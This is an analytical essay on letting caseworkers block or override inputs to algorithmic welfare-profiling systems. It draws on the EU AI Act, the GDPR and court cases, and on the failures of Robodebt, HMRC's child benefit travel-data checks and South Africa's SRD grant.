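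People may also say less about drug use or mental illness when others can overhear, and so appear to need less help. Only two of the six shelters that the researcher visited held intake interviews in semi-private rooms where nobody else could listen. Moon and colleagues also cite research by Nielsen and colleagues, who found that attentive caseworkers with good rapport could nudge clients into sharing personal information, which the caseworkers then turned into data. Two people with the same troubles can therefore end up with different profiles depending on their rapport with the interviewer.

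Karusala and colleagues found that when a risk score did not fit a homelessness worker's view of a client's vulnerability, the worker sometimes reassessed the client to justify a match with a particular service. This might be very good practice if the client did not yet trust anyone at the first interview, because the second set of answers would then be more accurate. But the worker may instead have kept asking until the answers produced the score they wanted. An agency that keeps only the latest answers can't tell which happened.

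A block would suit the man from the hospital better than a correction or a reassessment. The worker could leave his answer on file, mark it as doubtful and have the software treat his health as unknown until someone asked him again. But he might see the mark and learn that the staff did not believe him, and they could lose the trust they were trying to build.

Toronto also limits the influence of old entries without asking staff to judge them. Shelters can see only a person's service history with their own organisation, and one supervisor said this gives people a fresh start. In Irena's case, a similar rule would hide the old tick from her new caseworker. However, staff ask the same questions repeatedly, and tired or frustrated clients start giving inconsistent answers.

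### Would a formal control bring these changes into the open?

The argument for an official block-and-restore control is that it would let caseworkers adjust a profile without falsifying the record. A block keeps the original value on file, so colleagues would not mistake an answer chosen to change the profile for a fact, and the false answer would not enter the data for later models. The Wisconsin interviews support part of this argument, because staff described changing the ratings as the only way to use their judgement.

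The obvious objection is that counsellors in Poland had an official override and still preferred to work around the software. However, the software logged overrides, and staff in those offices felt watched. Their behaviour shows that staff avoid a control they think will get them into trouble, but not that they would avoid every control.

Staff's goals also matter. The table applies the proposed control to the cases above, and the judgements in its two right-hand columns are inferences.

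| What the worker wants | Would a block help? | What would probably work better |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a carer's pay from falling | Rarely; blocking a sign of need would lower the pay | A separate decision on pay |
| To prepare for a crisis that comes every winter | No, because the profile has no entry for it yet | A field for expected needs, with dates |
| To place a child when the right kind of home is full | Only by hiding the child's needs from the software | An override of the placement that leaves the needs on file |
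| To set aside a doubtful answer until someone can ask again | Yes | A block until the next meeting |
| To stop an old health entry from lowering a score | Yes | A correction if the entry is false, otherwise a block |

Letting caseworkers block an entry therefore replaces hidden changes to inputs only when they object to that particular entry. Most of the Wisconsin changes did not come from such objections. Staff there objected to the payment rule and mainly wanted to raise ratings.

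Even where a block is appropriate, staff will use it only if it takes little time. Wisconsin caseworkers are supposed to interview teachers and others who know the child, but with high caseloads they often speak only to the foster carers. The agency also judges them partly on how promptly they submit the assessment. Staff under that pressure will not fill in a long form to explain one disputed rating. The short reason and date in the specification are probably about as much as they will fill in.

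Using the control to override or block part of a profile must not count against staff either. If they expect trouble each time they use it, they will stop using it and keep quietly changing the inputs.

The reason field is harder to get right. Many real reasons are awkward, such as "the carer will give notice if we cut her pay" or "there is no bed at the recommended level". If the form accepts only reasons about the child, staff will make one up, and the agency will have a false explanation as well as a false rating. The form should also let staff report a shortage or a bad rule. Such a report need not justify the block, but it should go to someone who can deal with the cause.

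That person may not want to hear it. Inside the Wisconsin agency, supervisors described the practice freely, and new staff learned from older colleagues how to raise a rate without attracting attention. The state, which pays the rates, was the outsider most likely to object. If hundreds of caseworkers recorded that carers would leave without more money, the state would have to pay more, find other carers or refuse. If it refused, caseworkers would still have to house the same children and would still know how to change the ratings.

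Irena's caseworker can untick the health box in a second, without asking anyone, and the change never expires. A block takes longer, and someone can refuse it. If the box covers past impairments, unticking it falsifies the file, but on screen it looks like an ordinary correction. An agency that wants staff to choose the block therefore has to make false corrections a little harder, for example by keeping the old value and asking what evidence supports the new one. The check should be light, because it also slows down every honest correction.

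On this evidence, a formal control would probably bring some hidden changes into the open, mainly those made because a worker has a specific, respectable objection to an entry. It would do much less about changes that staff make to obtain money or find a place. Agencies themselves would have to produce the advance evidence that Green asks for.

### Finding out what staff hide

An agency could check whether hidden changes had declined by having independent assessors re-interview one random sample of clients before it introduces the control and another a year later, and comparing the answers with the files. A rise in the number of blocks would not show a decline, because staff might use blocks and still make hidden changes. Suppose assessors found unjustified answers in 20% of 200 files at the start. A fall to 17% in another 200 files could easily be chance, but a fall to 10% would be clear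 evidence of improvement. A comparison with offices that did not yet have the control would help rule out other causes.

The assessors would not always be right, because clients change between interviews and may trust a familiar caseworker more than a stranger. The agency would do better to have assessors see clients within a few days and to look for errors that consistently favour one result. It could also check whether ratings cluster just above the points at which pay rises. This check costs almost nothing but cannot show which individual ratings are false.

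Whether clients benefit is harder to establish. In Wisconsin, the best argument for inflating a rating is that it keeps a child in a stable home. But caseworkers have most reason to inflate ratings when a placement is already at risk, so children with inflated ratings might move more often than others even if the extra money helped. A fair comparison would be with equally unstable placements where the carers did not get the extra money. The state could make this comparison by introducing stable pay in some counties before others and counting how many children had to move in each group.

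## What the law requires of human control

From December 2027, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require that people can override many of the algorithms that welfare agencies use. It does not expressly require any control over single inputs, so an agency could comply and still give Irena's caseworker no way to block the health tick. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, provides something like a block, but only the client can use it.

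### The power to override an output

The AI Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to July 2026, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

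- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

The fourth item covers overriding the output and declining to use the system. Nothing on the list mentions inputs. A lawyer might argue that blocking an entry counts as intervening in the system's operation, or that seeing Irena's score with and without the tick helps her caseworker interpret it. A provider could reasonably offer a block control on those grounds, but a system with a clear explanation and a working override would probably satisfy the article without a block control.

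Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The agency would decide whether to require a second signature on a permanent block.

As a "deployer", the agency must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These people don't have to be caseworkers. The Swedish service, for example, could have argued that its working group on exceptions was the human overseer, but that argument is weak if caseworkers have stopped bringing cases to the group, because it can't override the profile in cases it never hears.

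Two of the deployer's duties affect inputs. Where the agency controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A health field full of outdated ticks might breach that duty, although the natural remedy is to fix the field for everyone. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions are written for a complete profile, caseworkers who blank a field are using the system in an untested way, so the provider should build the control for blanking fields. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

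### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a), which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* lists protection on loss of employment among these benefits and services. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection.

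The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and its *Essential Services* page apply these points to examples.

| Use | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether a client should get unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Prioritising applications for unemployment support when resources are limited | High-risk |
| Ranking applicants for social housing, or rationing home-care hours | High-risk |
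| Matching candidates to vacancies for an agency's caseworkers | High-risk |
| Recommending vacancies to a jobseeker who alone sees and controls the results | Outside point 4(a) |
| Using anonymised data to match people with support services and pre-fill applications | Outside point 5(a) |
| Deciding which official should assess an application | Outside point 5(a) |

The examples don't include a score like Irena's. If the score decides who gets a scarce training place, it resembles prioritising unemployment support, and an agency would be unwise to assume it is exempt. The examples for benefits and services also don't mention the screening of reports about children. That case is harder because an investigation is not a benefit that people apply for.

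Under the draft guidelines, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so keeping a caseworker in charge does not change its status. High-risk systems must have human oversight. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as scheduling interviews, but not for one that profiles people. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

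The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, according to the employment lawyers Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec (2026) in *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*. A tool that learns from past hiring decisions meets this test, but a spreadsheet that applies rules somebody wrote does not. The old Flemish targets based on age would therefore fall outside the Act. A fixed formula for foster carers' pay like Wisconsin's probably would too, even though it affects where children live.

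### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) both give this date. The latter adds that the date is fixed and will not move if the standards are late again.

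Systems already in service on that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. In the original 2024 text, the deadline for these systems was 2 August 2030.

If an agency adds a block control to an old system in 2028, a regulator might treat the addition as a significant change under these rules, and all the other duties would then start early. An agency that wants the control therefore has a reason to build it before December 2027.

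### The client's rights over an entry

The GDPR gives clients rights over the data itself. A proposal to amend it was still under negotiation in November 2026, so the details may change.

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. Irena can demand that the agency untick the box if it is meant to describe her present health. If it covers past impairments, she could ask for a note that she has recovered, but the software can't read the note, so her score would stay at 24%.

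Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a client who disputes the accuracy of an entry can have its use restricted for as long as the agency needs to check it. During that time, the agency may store the entry but may otherwise use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. Under Recital 67, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, the system should also show clearly that the data are restricted.

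This suits Irena while she waits five weeks for her doctor, provided the box describes her present health. But the agency isn't allowed to use the tick in the meantime, and a table like the Austrian one has no row for a client without that entry. The agency can decide her case without a score until the check is finished, or build a way to calculate a score without the entry. The GDPR doesn't require the second option, but deciding cases without scores will be inconvenient for an agency that depends on them if many clients exercise the right.

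A client can use Article 21 to object to an entry that is true but misleading, if the agency processes the data on the basis of its public task. Her objection must rest on grounds relating to her particular situation, and a healed injury seems a good one. The agency must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, and she can have the data restricted while it decides whether it has such grounds. The agency might reply that it can't ration places fairly unless it uses the same entries for everyone, and a court could well take that seriously.

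A caseworker's block would differ from a legal restriction in most respects.

| | Restriction under Article 18 | Caseworker's block, as specified earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The client | The client or the caseworker, and both must agree |
| Usual ground | The client disputes the entry's accuracy or has objected to its use | The entry misleads about this client, even if it is true |
| What it stops | Almost every use except storage | Use in this client's score or matches |
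| When it ends | When the agency has checked the entry or decided on the objection | On a named event or date |
| Whether the agency can refuse | Only if the legal conditions are missing | Yes |
| Notice before restoration | A legal duty | Only if the agency's own rules require it |

The third row affects model training. An agency can still train the model on an entry that a caseworker has blocked, but it probably can't train it on a legally restricted entry until the restriction ends.

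An agency must also ensure that caseworkers record disputed entries separately from ordinary requests for a block. If Irena says the tick is wrong and her caseworker records this as an ordinary request, a reviewer might refuse it or let it lapse without telling her, and she would lose protection that the law gives her. The form should therefore ask first whether the client disputes the entry.

### When a score is already a decision

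Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards, with stricter conditions where the decision uses health data. Agencies have usually argued that the software only calculates and a caseworker decides.

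In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made that reply harder to rely on. In case C-634/21, a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted to close a gap in who had to explain the refusal. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

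The test depends on what staff do with scores, so records of how they use them become legal evidence. The Polish acceptance rate of 99.4% looks like strong reliance, though counsellors may simply have agreed with the software. Rambjer's results near the Swedish cut-off are better evidence, because they suggest caseworkers gave the recommendation little weight there.

Blocking part of a profile does not by itself make the decision a human one. Suppose Irena's caseworker blocks the tick, the score rises to 30%, and the software moves her to the middle group. The caseworker chose one of the inputs, but the score still determined the group. An override, or a considered choice to accept the new result, is stronger evidence that a person decided. An agency that relies on human involvement as its legal defence should therefore have the caseworker record their assessment of the new score.

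In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

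A screen that shows Irena's score with and without the tick gives this kind of explanation. The Swedish letters list factors without their values or direction, so they would probably not meet that standard where it applies.

The right to this information may not apply to an agency whose caseworkers make the decisions themselves. In a 2026 ruling, reproduced by gesetzefinden.at (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court linked the right to decisions covered by Article 22, which include a score that plays a decisive role in someone else's decision. The better an agency proves that its caseworkers decide, the less it may have to explain about the software. The AI Act will partly fill this gap from December 2027. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 entitles many of those affected to an explanation of the system's role in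 the decision.

### The Austrian case

The dispute over the Austrian employment service's model tested these rules on a score like Irena's. Much of the dispute concerned caseworkers' power to change the group the software had assigned.

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021. According to a ministerial answer to the Austrian Parliament, the authority made the decision on 16 August because the system lacked a legal basis. The authority also doubted that giving caseworkers the final say was a sufficient safeguard, because it could not rule out that staff would routinely adopt the computed results.

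The service appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. The court found a legal basis in the statute governing the service. It also treated the caseworker's final decision as enough to keep the system outside Article 22. It relied on what the rules allowed caseworkers to do, although the authority's concern had been how they might behave.

The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), which ruled on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The service largely won on the legal basis. The court's *RS Vwgh 2023/12/21 Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), an official summary of one point in the ruling, explains that assessing someone's job chances is not a preparatory step towards an official decision on benefits, even if the person already receives them. Another of the court's summaries classes the work as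 private-law activity, which does not have to meet the stricter conditions Austrian law sets when public authorities interfere with data protection.

But the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the 2020 judgment and sent the case back. After SCHUFA, a caseworker's formal right to make the final decision no longer settled the matter, so the lower court had to establish how far the choice of group depended on the computed value. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) therefore discusses the credit score and the employment score as one line of cases.

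On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that caseworkers did more than approve the software's results. They were trained to assess job prospects independently, had explicit authority to correct the computed value, and personally interviewed the jobseeker before every assessment. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* also reports that the ruling rested on the caseworkers' power to decide.

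All three findings concern how the service had arranged the work. The system never entered regular use, so there was no record of how caseworkers used their authority in ordinary practice. Polish counsellors also interviewed clients and could overrule the software, but they accepted nearly all of its results. The Austrian facts support the view that training, authority and an interview can make human involvement real, but an agency with those arrangements and an override rate close to zero should not assume that it would win a similar case. The ruling is also open to Green's criticism that formal oversight can legitimise a tool without making it safer.

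The court relied on caseworkers' power to override the software's output. They could correct the value the software had computed without having to make it ignore an entry.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete the system's data before it won the case, and that the project is over. The article dates the original ban to 19 August.

### The British and Californian tests

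Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Act is otherwise more permissive than Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation may generally leave a significant decision to software if it informs the person, lets her make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including health data, remain under tighter limits. If the software replaced Irena's blocked tick with an estimate of her health, a British agency would have a poor argument that the block freed it from those limits, because the decision would still rest on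 a guess about her health.

California's test is more concrete. In 2025, its privacy agency adopted regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act that cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations bind private businesses, not public agencies, so a welfare office can use them only as a model.

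Irena's caseworker would probably pass the Californian test if she read the physiotherapist's letter, blocked the tick and considered whether the new group was right. If she blocked the tick and let the software do the rest, she might fail the second condition. An auditor could check this in a file more easily than whether she had met the vaguer British standard. But a Polish counsellor who studied a profile, knew it was wrong and accepted it to avoid trouble could still meet all three conditions.

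### Records an agency would need

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Such a log may show when someone blocked a field, but not whether they had a good reason. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what prompts them to intervene and where they refer problems.

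An agency would need somewhat more for blocks. The list combines the rules above, and no single law requires all of it.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The original entry and score, the value used instead, the new score and the version of the model | That the file is intact, and what the block changed |
| Whether the client disputed the entry or objected to its use | That the agency respected her rights under Articles 16, 18 and 21 |
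| The reason and evidence, written before the new score appears | That the caseworker did not choose the entry for its effect |
| The caseworker's decision to accept or override the new score, with a reason | That a person made the final decision |
| Who approved the block, with their training and authority | That the overseer was competent to act |
| The end date, any notice to the client and the result of the check | That the block did not lapse or continue by accident |
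| Requests that the agency refused, and why | That similar clients got similar answers |

A reviewer can use these files to confirm that each block was lawful and still miss unfairness between groups. Suppose that 100 clients born in the country and 100 immigrants each have an outdated health entry, and that caseworkers block 30 entries in the first group and 15 in the second (invented figures). All 45 blocks may be well founded, and a reviewer who reads them will find nothing wrong. The agency will see the problem only if it also checks clients whose entries nobody blocked and compares the groups.

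Six months is also too short to check blocks against clients' later employment, because the long-term score covers two years. The agency needs to keep the records longer, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, and a reason such as "has a letter about her back" is health data. The agency could keep the full reason until the time for an appeal has passed, and after that only the field, the dates, the two scores and a coded reason. Researchers could still match those to later employment, and Irena's next caseworker would no longer find a description of her injury in this record.

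## Benefit systems in which wrong data could not be stopped in time

A log of blocks protects clients only if someone acts on it. In Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, benefit agencies demanded money back, suspended payments or rejected claims because they misread data about people's income or travel. None of the three is known to have let staff block an input, so the effect of a block can only be inferred. But the audits and court records show fairly clearly when staff could have intervened and when it would have been too late.

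### False debts from averaged income

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with tax office figures. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures often covered much longer periods, so the scheme spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

Take Dana, an invented student, and simplified rules. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. From July to December, Dana earns nothing and correctly receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she leaves the benefit for a job that pays $1,000 a fortnight, and by the end of June she has earned $13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $500 each. The scheme would conclude that she had earned $500 a fortnight while on the benefit, and that she owed

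13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $2,275

although she owed nothing. If Dana really had earned $500 in every fortnight, the same calculation would have been right. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that stable earnings are an unlikely assumption for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students.

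The inquiry's final report in July 2023 found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each.

Dana's $13,000 figure is true and needs no correction, but a caseworker could have helped her by blocking it as evidence about July to December and relying on her fortnightly reports. Officers did something similar under the older practice, when they examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could ask employers for details before deciding whether a debt existed. According to Self-Employed Australia, which reproduces part of the inquiry's report, Robodebt allowed the department to act on the tax data without confirmation from anyone. Recipients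 had to disprove the figure, or the system would automatically raise a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. An officer no longer had to look at Dana's file before the debt existed, so officers had no routine opportunity to block the figure.

Restoring the officers' checks would have protected the people whose files the officers got to. But they had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and at that rate, checking the files of 381,000 people would have taken about 19 years. Blocking averaging in Dana's case also would not have made it lawful for the next person.

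### Warnings that did not stop Robodebt

Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, had reservations about the robodebt proposal in 2014 because it was going forward without testing. Other public servants told the royal commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

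The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to the summary of the Royal Commission's report. In 2020 the government reduced the debts based on averaged income to zero.

People with more authority than a caseworker also failed to stop the robodebt scheme. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about government, left the question of legality out of a 2017 report. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, reports the inquiry's finding that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how lawyers at the Department of Social Services asked in September 2017 for advice to justify averaging while others were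 questioning whether it was lawful. The Goulburn Post reports testimony from Renee Leon, a former head of the Department of Human Services, that the minister, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. It also reports his reply that he had worked hard to get legal advice and close it down.

A log of blocks would have given these people better evidence, but I would be surprised if it had changed the outcome much before 2019, because they lacked mainly the willingness to act on what they had already heard.

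### Holidays that looked like emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad normally loses it, but many do not report the move. HMRC therefore had the Home Office match claimants against airline records and identify anyone who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the main account of what followed.

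The records showed who intended to fly, so someone who cancelled at the last minute could still appear to have left. One mother never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. People who flew out and came back by ferry or train could appear never to have returned, as could Northern Irish families who flew home to Dublin and crossed the land border.

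HMRC knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for continuing British employment in Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and dropped the cases where they found it. This check removed 13% of the matches that HMRC investigated. The experienced staff were not available in time for the August 2025 rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll records were too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process. HMRC suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and by October it had suspended them for 23,794 claimants.

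HMRC says that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend. That may matter for the legal tests of human involvement, but it did little to help the parents. An option to block the travel record would have helped little more, because the temporary staff had no reason to use it. Unlike the hotline workers in Allegheny County, they had no second record to check the travel record against, because HMRC had decided that they could not interpret the payroll data.

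Staff learned what was wrong when parents rang, after their payments had stopped. From late October, HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which in effect let staff set the travel record aside on the parent's word. It also trained the new staff to run a simpler payroll check on every open case. By mid-November, this check had restored 5,327 payments without parents having to prove anything, and it also reached parents who had not called or could not get through.

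HMRC found 38% of the rollout cases ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, and it attributes the difference to the telephone route, which made exceptions easier. The audit office agrees that the route probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some parents who had emigrated may have kept their payments.

### How many of the parents were entitled

Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 parents had resumed by the end of December. Press reports that these 17,048 parents were entitled to the benefit overstate the figure, because a resumed payment is not a finding of entitlement. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* gives an earlier count from a minister, and the audit office gives a later one.

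| Date | Number | Share of 23,794 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 63% | Claimants confirmed as eligible, according to a Treasury minister |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | Just under 72% | Payments resumed, according to Marks |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 59% | 8,829 confirmed as eligible and 5,327 cleared by the payroll check |

By April, HMRC had also found 9,010 claimants ineligible, and 628 cases were still open. It had completed only a tenth of these ineligible cases by the end of December, so some parents' payments may have resumed and then stopped again. That would explain much of the gap between the second and third rows, but not why the minister's earlier count of eligible parents is higher than the final one. The April figure is the best available, though it is unaudited and relies on the simpler payroll check, which HMRC says favoured claimants.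 On any of the three counts, most of the families who lost their payments should probably have kept them.

### Bank deposits counted as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with almost no money. It pays R370 a month to people whose income is no more than R624. The social security agency checked applicants against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and then asked their banks how much money had come into their accounts that month.

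Suppose an applicant, Thandi, has no income, and her brother sends her R800 to pass on to their mother. The bank check counts the R800 as her income, which puts her over the limit. The bank result prevails over databases that correctly show she has no job. On appeal, she may not submit anything she did not provide when she applied, so she cannot add a letter from her brother.

In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria struck down both checks. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. He found it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. He held that income means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the R800. He also ruled against the ban on new evidence in appeals and the requirement to apply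 online.

A caseworker who could block the deposit would have solved Thandi's problem, but the process was fully automated. In the judgment, Twala objected to leaving conflicts between the two checks to officials with "unfettered discretion", although he had just said that the rules gave priority to the bank. An agency that let staff set deposits aside would therefore need to tell them which kinds do not count, such as loans and money held for a relative.

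The organisations that brought the case made a fallback request that was very close to a system-wide block. If the court would not strike down the bank check, they asked it to order the agency to disregard the check's results for every applicant until the court was satisfied that the agency had fixed the faults. The check would have stayed in the regulations but out of use.

The government has a substantial case for keeping the check. The Treasury argued that no other method verified income as reliably, that without it the grant would go to people who did not need it, and that a narrower definition of income could raise costs by up to R60 billion a year. It said a broader appeal could deal with wrongful refusals. Twala found the cost estimate speculative and concluded that the government was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down. If he is right, the agency had a motive to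 refuse its staff any power to block deposits, since each justified block would have added a recipient.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, so the High Court's findings may still change on appeal. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the wait was delaying a planned replacement for the grant. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

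### When selection itself is the burden

In 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been trialling a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff decide the outcome of each review. It is unclear whether they can take a claim off the review list, or have the model ignore an item of data, before anyone contacts the claimant.

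Claimants have to go through a review even when the final decision is correct. In the Child Benefit checks, many parents who turned out to be eligible first received a 14-page letter with 73 questions, and some had to find bank statements and medical records. If a reviewer can block a misleading entry only after opening the case, the claimant has already received the letter. A useful control would let staff check the entries behind a selection before the letter is sent, and remove the claim from the review if one of them was plainly out of date.

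The selection stage also needs a different safeguard against favouritism. Claimants whom staff drop from the list never find out and have no reason to complain, so a second official should check a sample of dropped claims. The department should also review some claims at random, because staff who see only the claims the model selects cannot tell whether an entry is misleading more often in those claims than in others.

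HMRC made selection less harmful in its second rollout, which began in March 2026. Staff check payroll records first, and parents have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. The audit office reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is considering using the same travel data. The department could adopt these safeguards from the start.

### One client, one group or everyone

Blocking part of one client's profile suits an error specific to that client, but the cases above mostly involved a source or rule that produced the same kind of error for thousands of people.

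| Case | What a block for one person could do | What the fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's averaged income | Prevent her debt, if an officer saw the file first | An end to averaging, because the rule was unlawful |
| A cancelled flight | Restore one family's payments after a call | A payroll check before any suspension |
| Thandi's R800 | Let her qualify, if the process had a caseworker | A new definition of income, if the High Court's ruling stands |
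| Irena's old health entry | Correct the effect on her score | An end date for the field, if many entries are outdated |

Repairing cases one at a time can prolong a general fault. People who complain get a remedy, the complaints stop, and managers can say that the safeguards work. The South African Treasury argued this way about appeals, but the argument leaves out people who don't complain and people who never applied. Between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect, applications for the grant fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The share approved stayed at about 69%, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, and staff cannot block an entry for someone who has no file.

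Agencies can also block a data source for one group while still using it where it works. About 800 of the British families lived in Northern Ireland, where the land border made the travel records especially misleading. HMRC at first left all Northern Irish claimants out of the second rollout. In April 2026 it brought back those who had travelled anywhere other than Ireland, because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rate in the rest of the country.

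Caseworkers should not be able to block a data source for everyone, since one mistaken official could stop thousands of justified checks. But someone must have that power. HMRC had no single official responsible for the Child Benefit exercise, and staff at a workshop had moved the payroll check without formally assessing the risk.

### Clusters of blocks as a warning

The British figures suggest how early repeated blocks on one field might reveal a general fault. HMRC took calls equal to 4% of its open enquiries in the week of 15 September 2025, and 13% two weeks later. Over the next three weeks it opened another 13,863 enquiries, well over half the total. It recognised the problem around the middle of October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. Complaints about Child Benefit, which HMRC was also monitoring, did not rise.

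Blocks would be more informative than calls, because each would name the travel record and give a reason. The agency would still need a baseline for comparison, because even in the successful pilot, 39% of the families under enquiry turned out to be eligible. A large number of blocks would not by itself have shown that the rollout was going wrong. A single caseworker who dislikes a field can also produce a cluster of blocks, so the agency should count how many caseworkers are blocking it and check a sample of their reasons.

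Blocks would also have come too late for the first families, since staff would have learned the facts from parents who had already lost money. A random check could have come sooner. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries before it scaled up in mid-September. If experienced staff had run the payroll check on a random 200 of them, HMRC would have expected, from the pilot's rate, to find about 26 people who still had jobs in Britain. At the rate HMRC later found, staff would have found about 44, far more than chance would explain. The looser check accounts for part of that difference, but the difference would have justified a closer look before HMRC suspended payments to another 20,000 families.

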